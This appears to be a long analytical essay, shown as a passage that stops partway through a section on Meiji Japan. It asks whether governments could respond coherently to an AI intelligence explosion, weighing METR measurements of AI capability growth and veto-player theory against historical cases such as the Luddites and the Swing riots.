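# Can political institutions respond coherently to a technological singularity? Evidence from past and present technological shocks

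## The argument that politics will fail, and how history can test it

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines drive technological change so fast that people can no longer follow or predict it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the term famous in 1993, when he predicted that it would transform the human condition. The usual explanation of how it might start dates from the mid-1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better at designing machines, so each generation of machines would build a better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

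*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI systems take over AI research and produce better systems, which then act as a larger and faster research staff and produce better systems still. Software matters most in the near term because a company can use an improved model to develop its successor almost at once, while a new generation of chips requires years of construction and manufacturing. If research were fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

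Several frictions could slow this acceleration. Good ideas get harder to find. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and both are limited. Some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more. In the simplest models, the outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time total research doubles. Progress slows if r is below 1, holds steady if it is 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. This calculation assumes there are no other obstacles, and the estimates of r rest on little data.

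AI progress has already begun to accelerate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson argued that a doubling rules out the view that scarce computing power would stall the loop of AI improving AI at the start. Scarce computing power could still stall it later, and Davidson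 considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable, but the possibility is serious enough to ask what governments would do.

### Three claims about government

One common answer is that governments would fail. The argument for this combines claims that can be true or false separately, though people usually present them together.

One claim is that politics will be dysfunctional, unable to make decisions or carry them out even when most of those involved want action. Another is that rigidity, an attachment to existing arrangements, will block adaptation. Rigidity can occur on any side of politics, as ministries defend their procedures, professions their licences, and companies and unions their positions. The remaining claim is that the public, frightened by the results and shut out of the decisions, will protest outside normal lawmaking, through marches, blockades, boycotts or the destruction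 of machines.

The most violent version of the argument dates from early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. In this scenario, AI puts half the workforce out of a job within a few years. The US government responds with emergency payments of $1,000 to $3,000 a month, which keep the peace for some weeks. Then people who once had careers realise that the pay cut is permanent, and hear technology executives promise that everyone will soon merge with the machines. Crowds destroy the data centres and kill the researchers, and industrial civilisation may collapse too.

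The argument has some reasoning behind it, despite its melodrama. People adapted to cars, television and smartphones, but those inventions came years apart and left most livelihoods intact. If new technologies arrive close together and eliminate most livelihoods, past adaptation is poor evidence that people will adapt again. A country still fighting over immigration and the minimum wage is also unprepared, and has barely begun to discuss what would replace a career.

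Critics doubt that AI would cause a general revolt, for several reasons. Most jobs involve physical work or personal contact, so an AI that can only think and communicate would leave most people employed, and by the time it could do the rest, it might be too powerful for any crowd to stop. Nuclear weapons, climate change and internet surveillance have all given the public cause for a general revolt, and none has come. A state grown rich on AI could also hire enough police to contain one, and attacks on data centres might not stop the AI, because copies of their files are kept in several distant places. Those who predict revolt reply that none of the earlier dangers took away the incomes of hundreds of millions of people at once. That is a fair reply, but it limits their claim to cases where the loss of work is broad, sudden and permanent. Nothing up to December 2026 had met that condition,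 so the absence of a revolt so far proves little. Even if police did put down a revolt of the unemployed, the government's survival would do little to show that politics had not failed.

Political commentators in 2026 tend towards a milder version of the argument. They accept that people will find new things to want and new work to do, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects, but they doubt that the transition will be smooth. The Industrial Revolution made later generations rich, but there were unrest and revolutions along the way. This version is more plausible than the violent one but harder to test, because a forecast of large political effects that nobody can specify would fit almost any future.

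### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse base the argument on the speed of change. They imagine everything that people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. On this timeline, the first astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, three months before the destruction of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to choose a reply to the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a deadline of twenty-four hours would probably have led to a different and much riskier course.

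The argument depends on some things not speeding up with technology, namely human thought, conversation and learning, and the fixed calendars of institutions. American law, for instance, requires the Food and Drug Administration to give at least fifteen days' public notice of an advisory meeting, however urgent the drug. If everything sped up equally, only the dates of events would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second picture, in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People in that world are as intelligent as we are, but they have a tenth of the time to understand each development before the next one arrives.

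The thought experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the revolt scenario does. It gives a reason to expect worse decisions when events are compressed into less time, but MacAskill and Moorhouse say they do not consider fast progress worse than slow progress overall. It also doesn't establish how much worse the decisions would be, since AI advisers might help and the speed-up would be uneven, with mathematics and computing advancing quickly while drug development waited for trials. Political scientists have spent decades studying how institutions behave when events move faster than they can respond, though not with AI in mind.

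### Why governments stand still, and why they sometimes jump

The standard account of gridlock comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis's 2002 book *Veto Players*. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy, such as a president, a legislative chamber, a coalition partner, or sometimes a court. Policy can change only to an option that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Adding a veto player therefore shrinks the set of possible changes or leaves it unchanged.

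For example, suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict a rule is, and the current situation is 0, meaning no rule. Each player prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. A president whose ideal is 5 will accept anything above 0 and below 10. If a senate whose ideal is 2 must also agree, only rules below 4 can pass. If a court whose ideal is 0 must agree too, no rule can pass. Adding a chamber with an ideal of 3 to just the president and senate would change nothing, because it accepts every rule below 6 and they could already agree only on rules below 4.

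The same geometry also shows how gridlock can end, which writers who predict it usually leave out. The set of rules each player will accept depends on the status quo, and events can make the status quo worse without anyone passing a law. Suppose that after a disaster, everyone considers having no rule as bad as a rule at minus 6. The court, whose ideal is 0, now prefers any rule below 6 to doing nothing. The president and the senate accept all of those rules too, so a bargain is possible again even though the players and their preferences haven't changed. Fast technological change could therefore end a deadlock, as well as outpace institutions stuck in one, but only if the players agree about how bad things have become.

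Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones documented this alternation between stability and sudden change across American policy in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. Governments can attend to only a few problems at a time. The rest stay with specialists and interest groups, who make small changes to policy until a scandal, a disaster or a new way of describing the issue draws wide attention to one of them. The result may be a policy punctuation, which is a sudden, large change after a long period with almost none.

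Public budgets provide the best evidence. If governments adjusted spending smoothly to many independent signals, the yearly percentage changes in budget lines would roughly follow a bell curve, with plenty of moderate changes. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues tested this in a 2009 article, *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, with data from several Western democracies. Instead, the changes followed a power function, with many tiny adjustments, few moderate ones, and far more huge ones than a bell curve would predict. The pattern held in both presidential and parliamentary systems. In most countries increases were more abrupt than cuts, and local governments moved more smoothly than national ones.

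This partly supports the claim about rigidity, since governments do keep existing arrangements most of the time. But years of inaction are a poor guide to what happens the next year, because the same pattern includes both long periods of little change and sudden large shifts. Budgets also show only how much governments changed, and a large change can be a mistake. The theory does suggest a role for protest that the pessimistic argument overlooks, since a march or a blockade can draw attention to a neglected issue.

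Timing is a further difficulty, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. Collingridge still thought control was possible. He advised governments to worry less about forecasting and more about keeping their decisions easy to correct.

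### How far a capability grows while a rule is on its way

The worry about speed can be put as a formula. If a rule takes L months to arrive and a capability doubles every d months, then by the time the rule takes effect the capability has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The growth factor over the delay depends on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. Halving the delay reduces the factor to its square root, while halving the doubling time squares it.

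For AI, the most quoted value of d comes from METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software. A contested law ordinarily takes about 24 months, and the AI bills under discussion in the US Congress in 2026 may take as long. With L = 24 and d = 3.6, the exponent is 6.67 and the factor is about 102, so a rule drafted for today's models would apply to models with a time horizon about a hundred times as long.

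The result is very sensitive to d. METR originally estimated a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. After revising its task suite in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with 109 days using the older suite.

| Doubling time | Growth over 12 months | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3-fold | 11-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 102-fold |
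| 89 days | 17-fold | about 300-fold |

Even a small error in the doubling time matters. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That counts as robust, but if a doubling time of 3.6 months is off by 10% in either direction, the factor of 102 could be as low as 67 or as high as 170.

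The quantity that grows a hundredfold is a model's time horizon. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In early 2025 it was about an hour for the best models. Kinniment and colleagues found that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A 102-fold increase from 27 hours would bring the horizon to about 2,750 hours, or about sixteen months of full-time work.

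METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the measure, gave several reasons to distrust a claim like the previous sentence. A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish much faster, so it does not show how long a model can work alone. It also does not show what length of job can safely be handed over, because half the attempts fail and some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Horizons vary by field, and those for tasks that involve reading a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The test tasks are also self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people, so it is unclear exactly what a horizon of sixteen months would mean.

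In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recomputed the horizons using 228 tasks and 26 AI models and showed another problem with the scale, which is that equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models also lag in judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

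The most direct challenge comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), in which the writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts with figures on the work that AI does inside AI companies. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolated METR horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not change the formula's result, because it would lower the starting point and the end point by the same factor. But Naam also found that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If that continues, d is longer for real work than for test tasks, and 102 is too high for the capabilities that a law would address.

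So the formula is best used for comparing delays, not for prediction. Over five years it gives a factor of about 100,000, which is not credible. But it does show how much a government gains by doing the slow work of drafting and bargaining early. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Only the activation would then count towards L.

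### Reasons to doubt the argument

Scholars writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, argue that the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is a further stage of it rather than a sudden break. They treat large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a social technology, one that reorganises relations among people as markets and bureaucracies do. All three simplify a reality too complex for anyone to grasp into something manageable, such as a price, a census category or a generated paragraph. Societies learned to live with earlier social technologies by building more institutions. The scholars expect AI to solve some problems, worsen others and create new ones, as its predecessors did.

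This argument is a persuasive corrective to talk of omnipotent machines, and evidence on how organisations take up AI supports it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax authority that adopted a model to detect fraudulent firms. The model flagged them correctly and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for following up the flags. The example shows that a slow organisation slows the technology it uses, but it also shows how rigid institutions can be. The industrial precedent is reassuring only if there is enough time to adapt, since the institutions that brought industry under control took generations to build. If AI already does a large part of the work of improving AI, as the evidence from Anthropic suggests, the assumption that this stage will proceed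 at the speed of the earlier ones needs its own defence.

A quick response is also not necessarily a better one. Veto players block bad changes as readily as good ones, so a government with few of them makes its mistakes sooner. Robert Kennedy remarked that thirteen days of hesitation during the missile crisis produced a better decision than one day would have. Bullock and colleagues warn that advanced AI could give a state enough power to surveil and control its citizens that they can no longer restrain it, or strengthen private groups until the state can no longer govern them. A government that rushes to avoid the second danger may run into the first. Delay can still do harm, however, when the problem doubles every few months.

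The last objection is that greater intelligence can help choose better experiments but cannot speed up physical processes such as the growth of a cell culture. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated a researcher who looks for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. In the simulation, greater intelligence raises the chance of picking a productive hypothesis but does not change how long a test takes. When each test took 1 unit of time, as in software, a researcher who always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units. When each test took 100 units, as in a laboratory, the same researcher needed 902. The result follows largely from the assumption that tests keep their length, and better instruments or simulation might shorten them. Still, the assumption is reasonable for much of medicine,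 manufacturing and energy, where slow tests would give governments more time than the software figures imply.

The limit on physical speed may slow the response to a threat more than the threat itself. Chan and colleagues point out that defences often depend on the physical world more than threats do. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine.

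### Five tests of a coherent response

Checking this argument against history requires a standard for success that does not depend on whether one likes the result. A response counts as coherent if it passes five tests.

1. It comes in time, before the harm it addresses has grown beyond what the measure can handle.
2. It serves its stated aim, judged by what the government said it wanted.
3. Other public bodies do not undo it, whether courts, rival ministries, provinces or the next legislature.
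4. The government can enforce it, which means that someone can detect a breach and make the offender pay for it.
5. The government can revise it when the evidence changes, without starting again from nothing.

The basic measure for the test of time is response lag, the period from the first credible public warning of a problem to the first binding rule that addresses it. A binding rule is an enforceable law, regulation or treaty duty, so company promises and summit declarations do not count.

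The tests can conflict. A rule that is easy to revise may also be easy for an opponent to undo, and the difference depends on who makes the change and why. For example, an agency that tightens a limit after new measurements has revised the rule, while a court that strikes the rule down has undone it. Coherence is also a modest standard, since a cruel law can pass all five tests and a wise one can fail on enforcement. But it is the right standard here, because the argument being tested is that governments will be unable to respond sensibly at all.

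Different evidence would count against each claim. If a system with many veto players produced a timely and durable rule, that would count against the claim about dysfunction. If a government dismantled its own established arrangements under technological pressure, that would weaken the claim about rigidity. The claim about protest is that it will come and that it will make the response worse. If protest led to a workable rule, that would support the first part of the claim but contradict the second.

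### How historical cases can mislead

Selection bias is the most obvious hazard. People remember the technologies that caused a major fight or ended in a famous treaty, and forget the ones that governments handled quietly or ignored without consequence. The record also cannot contain the worst failures, because they would have left no historians to study them. A handful of cases chosen because they are well documented cannot show how often governments succeed. They can refute the claim that governments always fail, and they can show the steps by which a response succeeded or failed.

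Hindsight especially distorts the measurement of lag. Lag is measured from the first credible warning, but we now know which warnings were right. At the time, a correct warning was one among many false ones, and an official who waited for better evidence may have been sensible. A fair assessment has to be based on what informed people believed at the time, and has to take into account that governments that acted on every alarm would have acted wrongly many times. Crisis exercises, in which officials rehearse an AI emergency, avoid this problem because nobody knows the outcome in advance, though the participants know that nothing real is at stake.

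In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND considered whether historical cases resemble AI at all. He examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them, but also because he wanted cases that differed from one another. He based his comparison on whether the technology endangers safety or security, whether it has both civilian and military uses, how hard it is to enter the field, and whether there are physical objects that an inspector can count.

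None of the four matched AI. Nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI both require great resources and expertise, and some people fear both as a threat to humanity. But a bomb programme leaves fissile material, tests and missiles that outsiders can track, whereas an AI programme produces digital files. Encryption software also consists of digital files, and the US government failed to stop its spread. Vermeer concludes that the nuclear precedent is useful if dangerous AI systems continue to need vast resources and hardware that inspectors can monitor, but that genetic engineering is a closer guide if they become cheap and remain dangerous.

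An analogy therefore has to be examined feature by feature. The cases that follow, from textile machinery to a pandemic, each share something with a singularity, such as lost livelihoods, a rival with better weapons, or a hazard that grows exponentially, but none involved a technology that did most of the work of improving itself. A ten-year lag may also have been quick in one century and would be far too slow in another, so the cases should be compared by the lag relative to the speed of the problem, which is the ratio of L to d in the formula. Most of the problems did not double at a regular rate, and for those the comparison has to rest on judgment about how much harm had accumulated by the time the rule arrived.

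## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

The Luddites were English textile workers who raided workshops and mills, usually at night, and smashed machines. The raids began near Nottingham in March 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire within about a year. The raiders signed threatening letters as Ned Ludd, a legendary weaver who supposedly wrecked two stocking frames in 1779. Two decades later, farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines in the name of the fictitious Captain Swing.

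The original Luddites had specific grievances, though "Luddite" is now an insult for anyone wary of new technology, including AI. The Nottinghamshire knitters who broke stocking frames earned their living on them, and the machine was more than two hundred years old. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy stockings out of cut cloth, hired people who had served no apprenticeship, and lowered piece rates. They broke roughly a thousand frames in the first year, and often spared those of employers who paid the customary rate. The Yorkshire croppers, skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, opposed the shearing frame itself because it did their whole job. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used power looms and burned one mill at Westhoughton in 1812.

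### The legal routes they tried first

Workers in all these trades had gone to Parliament or the courts. The cotton weavers petitioned for regulated wages, and in 1800 Parliament gave them an arbitration act for pay disputes, which employers soon learned to evade. In 1808 the Commons rejected a minimum wage for weavers. The croppers had a stronger legal case. A Tudor statute banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap of cloth, and other old laws required apprenticeships. The croppers collected money, hired lawyers and prosecuted employers. Parliament responded by suspending the laws every year from 1803 and repealing them in 1809.

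In 1812 the framework knitters brought a bill against bad goods and underpayment. The Commons passed a weakened version, but the Lords rejected it. Parliament then abolished magistrates' power to fix wages in 1813 and the general apprenticeship rules in 1814. Workers could not legally bargain together, because the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned unions. They also could not vote the government out, since fewer than one man in ten had the vote (Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, 2024).

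Parliament repealed rules that had stood for about 250 years, while the workers defended them. This doesn't fit the claim that governments fail because they cling to existing arrangements. Attempts to help the workers failed because most members of Parliament had come to believe in free markets for labour, and because the people harmed by that belief had no seats.

### Parliament's response to the Luddites

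The Frame-Breaking Act, which became law on 20 March 1812, made frame-breaking punishable by death. Under an act of 1788, the maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation. Lord Byron opposed the new law in his first speech in the Lords. The government also sent about 12,000 troops into the disturbed counties, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In January 1813, seventeen men convicted by a special court at York were hanged, mostly for murder, robbery and an attack on a mill, which were capital crimes before the new law. At the end of that year Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation, but it restored the death penalty in 1817.

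This response was fairly coherent as a way of restoring order. It came within a year of the first raids, the government had the means to enforce it, and Parliament revised it twice. But it did not fully restore order, since raids continued in the Midlands until 1816, and it did nothing about wages.

### What happened to wages

Some workers displaced by machines avoided poverty. After riots against spinning machines in 1779, workers made no further attempt to stop the machines, because cheap yarn created so much weaving work that displaced spinners could become weavers. The handloom weavers had no comparable trade to enter. Acemoglu and Johnson report that their average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, a drop of more than half even after adjusting for prices. Over the same years, the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000.

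Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse to the power loom, but that is probably too simple for the early years, since Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Weaving was cheap to take up and easy to learn, so overcrowding in the trade may have caused much of the collapse before power looms had a large effect.

The dispute over workers as a whole is harder to settle. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker grew almost four times as much as real wages between 1780 and 1840. He named this lag in wages after Friedrich Engels, who had described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In Allen's model, new technology raised the demand for capital and with it the rate of profit. Owners reinvested their profits, and once there was enough capital, around the middle of the nineteenth century, wages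 began to rise as fast as productivity.

Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2020), disputes this with newer estimates of national output. Much of his argument depends on the choice of prices. Dividing wages by the cost of living shows what workers could buy, but calculating their share of national income requires dividing wages by the prices of what the country produced. Those prices fell relative to the cost of living as cotton goods and other exports became cheaper. On that basis, labour's share rose from 56% in 1800 to 59% in 1840, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 49%. The share going to profits also rose, at the expense of landlords.

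Other historians dispute the wage figures themselves. In *Unreal wages?* (2019), Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used payments to workers hired by the year, because day rates do not show how many days people worked. They concluded that the older series understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Gregory Clark's series is even more optimistic.

| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | Output per worker | Real wages |
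|---|---|---|
| Allen | 46% | 12% |
| Crafts, using the cost of living | 38% | 21% |
| Crafts, using the prices of national output | 38% | 44% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | 35% |
| Clark | – | 46.5% |

The cost of living is a better measure for explaining unrest than workers' share of national income, because people riot over what they can buy. Averages also hide the workers who lost out. Crafts warns against using the period as a precedent for traumatic labour-market shocks, but agrees that mechanisation devastated the handloom weavers.

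### The Swing riots and the threshing machine

The Swing riots provide better evidence on whether machines caused unrest, because they spread across thousands of parishes, only some of which had threshing machines. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husk, supplied up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold. After bad weather and poor harvests, riots broke out in Kent in August 1830, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties. Labourers smashed machines, burned haystacks and barns, and demanded food, money and higher wages, often 2s 6d a day.

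These labourers had fewer legal options than the textile workers. Magistrates could no longer fix wages, and the parish officers who decided on poor relief were often the labourers' own employers, the farmers. Troops put down the rising. The courts passed 252 death sentences, 19 of which were carried out, and about 500 people were transported to the Australian colonies as convicts.

Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Rage against the Machines* (2020), set out to measure the part that threshing machines played in the riots. Nobody had counted the machines at the time, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, from 1800 to July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or lease with a machine on it, and others were from manufacturers who listed their customers. Caprettini and Voth added machines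 mentioned in agricultural surveys and matched them to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no known machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

That comparison could be misleading. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers seemed ready to riot, which would hide part of the effect. Or some other feature of a parish, such as large farms, may have encouraged both machines and riots. To separate cause from correlation, Caprettini and Voth needed an instrumental variable, something that affected the number of machines and affected riots only through the machines.

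Differences in soil offer a way to test whether threshing machines caused the riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. A parish with less clay was therefore more likely to have a machine, for reasons unrelated to how discontented its labourers were. Parishes with only heavy soil had half as many machines as parishes with none, and about half as many riots. Soil type had no relation to the amount of unrest before 1830, to poor relief or to population density, so clay parishes did not have fewer riots simply because they were quieter places.

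With this method, each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in an ordinary regression. The larger figure probably overstates the effect of each machine, because newspapers advertised only a fraction of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement. If advertisements captured about one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and the effect is roughly 0.7 riots per machine. That is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

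The link was about a third as strong in parishes near a manufacturing town, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which poor families kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as suggestive, because the soil method loses power in smaller samples. The findings fit the forecast that mass unemployment will bring revolt, but suggest that it applies when people have no other way to earn a living.

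### The election of 1831

The rioters could not vote, but many of the farmers and landowners they threatened could. In November 1830 the Whigs formed a government that wanted to give seats to the industrial cities and votes to more property owners. Their reform bill survived a Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, called an election that served as a referendum on it.

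In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck used the timing of the riots, which peaked between the 1830 election and this one. Across the 244 English constituencies, they compared the number of riots within 10 km with the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies, controlling for earlier results. Each nearby riot raised that share by 0.47 percentage points, while riots 50 to 75 km away had no detectable effect. Places that later had riots had not voted differently in 1830, which suggests that the riots themselves changed votes, rather than some lasting feature of those places.

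The riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck also used travel time from Sevenoaks as an instrumental variable. This raised the estimate to about 2.5 points per riot. A third method, which matched constituencies that had riots with similar ones that had few or none, gave an estimate between the other two.

Estimates of the riots' effect vary widely. The average reform share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9% to 56.6%. The riots account for 5.2 of those points on the lowest estimate and about 11 on the matching estimate. With an average of 9.5 riots near each constituency, the highest estimate implies an effect of 24 points, in which case the Whigs would have lost ground without the riots. Aidt and Franck conclude that the Whigs owed their majority to the violence, but this holds only if one of the larger estimates is right. On the lowest estimate, the Whigs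 would still have won about half the English seats without the riots.

Their explanation is that voters who had seen riots first-hand began to fear a revolution in which urban radicals would ally with the rural poor. A limited reform could prevent this by winning over the middle classes. In Tsebelis's terms, the riots had made the status quo look worse.

The election was only one of five points at which the bill could have failed. The Lords rejected it that autumn, and it became law in June 1832 only after further riots in the towns and a promise from the king to create new peers if necessary. Aidt and Franck believe reform would have come eventually without the Swing riots, but not in 1832. The Great Reform Act increased the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but did not give farm labourers the vote.

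### Did the riots delay the machines?

Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the farm labourers were the most successful machine-breakers of the century, because threshing machines did not return on their former scale. Caprettini and Voth reported in a 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. They left this result out of the published article, so it only weakly supports Hobsbawm and Rudé's argument.

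The machines may also have been slow to return because they saved farmers little money. Labour was cheap in the southern countryside, and a farmer who replaced his threshers with a machine had to help support them through the poor rate, a local tax. Hobsbawm and Rudé themselves found that many farmers gave up their machines without much regret, so the riots may have tipped a decision that was already close.

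Violence did not stop the spread of textile machines. According to a petition quoted by the historian E. P. Thompson, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 to 1,462 between 1806 and 1817, despite the croppers' raids. In 1826 Lancashire weavers destroyed about a thousand power looms in a few days, yet Britain had at least 100,000 by 1833. By the mid-1820s a power loom worked up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and owners could keep hundreds of them in a guarded mill. Threshing machines stood in scattered barns and saved their owners much less. Violence therefore seems to have delayed machines only where they were barely profitable.

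### Whether protest was irrational and made policy incoherent

The machine-breakers chose their targets too carefully to be called irrational. In 1952 Hobsbawm described the practice as "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered across hundreds of cottages could not easily strike, but by breaking machines they could make it expensive for an employer to cut rates, and some Nottingham employers did raise them. The regional pattern of the Swing riots also fits a response to lost income. It is harder to explain why any one person would risk hanging for a wage rise that the whole parish would share, and riots also broke out in parishes without known machines, so anger and imitation must have played a part.

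There is some evidence that protest made policy incoherent. In November 1830 magistrates in Norfolk advised farmers to stop using threshing machines and raise wages. In December the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates everywhere to resist such demands and to protect the machines like any other property. So for a few weeks two parts of the state had opposing policies. But Parliament had failed to help the weavers and croppers for years before anyone in those trades joined the Luddites, so protest cannot explain that failure.

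The protest also contributed to a lasting constitutional reform, but the reform did little for the protesters. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief attributed 300 of 410 reports of Swing riots to low wages and unemployment. The same year, the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law intended to deny relief to able-bodied people unless they entered a workhouse.

### How long protection took

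Doctors in Manchester warned about the long hours children worked in cotton mills in 1784. Parliament passed a first law in 1802, limiting the working day of pauper apprentices to twelve hours, and a second in 1819 for other children in cotton mills. Neither provided for paid inspectors, and mill owners widely ignored both. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day, and appointed four inspectors to enforce the rules. The response lag was therefore 18 years for the first law and 49 years for the first one that the government seriously tried to enforce.

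The Swing riots did little directly to bring about the Factory Act. The Act came from a separate campaign for shorter working hours, and a committee of the unreformed Parliament had already heard evidence from mill workers in 1832.

The displaced adults got even less. In 1835 a parliamentary committee recommended regulating the handloom weavers' wages, but the Commons refused. By 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

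The delay was long, but the technology also spread slowly by modern standards. Between 1813 and 1833, the number of power looms in Britain grew 42-fold, doubling about every 3.7 years. A capability that doubles every 3.6 months, as AI time horizons did in 2026, grows 42-fold in about 19 months.

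## Japan and China facing industrial technology, 1853 to 1895

Japan and China first encountered industrial technology as a foreign military threat. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842 with a small force that included steam gunboats. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry led four American warships, two of them steamers, into the bay of Edo (now Tokyo) and demanded that Japan open its ports. Both countries had to sign treaties that limited their tariffs and exempted foreign residents from local courts.

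Soon after the Opium War, the Chinese scholar Wei Yuan published a book urging China to resist the foreigners by learning their superior techniques. The book attracted keener interest in Japan, where publishers reprinted it in the 1850s.

### Japan abolishes its domains

Japan had an emperor with no real power and a shogun, a hereditary military ruler from the Tokugawa family, who governed about 15% of the country directly. Some 260 lords ruled the rest as separate domains, with their own armies, taxes and laws. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2017) points out that Japan had no national treasury or army.

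The shogun's government began to build a modern navy after Perry's visit, but its concessions to foreigners discredited it. In 1868 four domains, led by Satsuma and Choshu, defeated it in a civil war and formed a government in the name of the young Emperor Meiji. They had promised to expel the foreigners, but once in power they dropped the promise and continued the shogunate's programme of Westernisation at a much faster pace.

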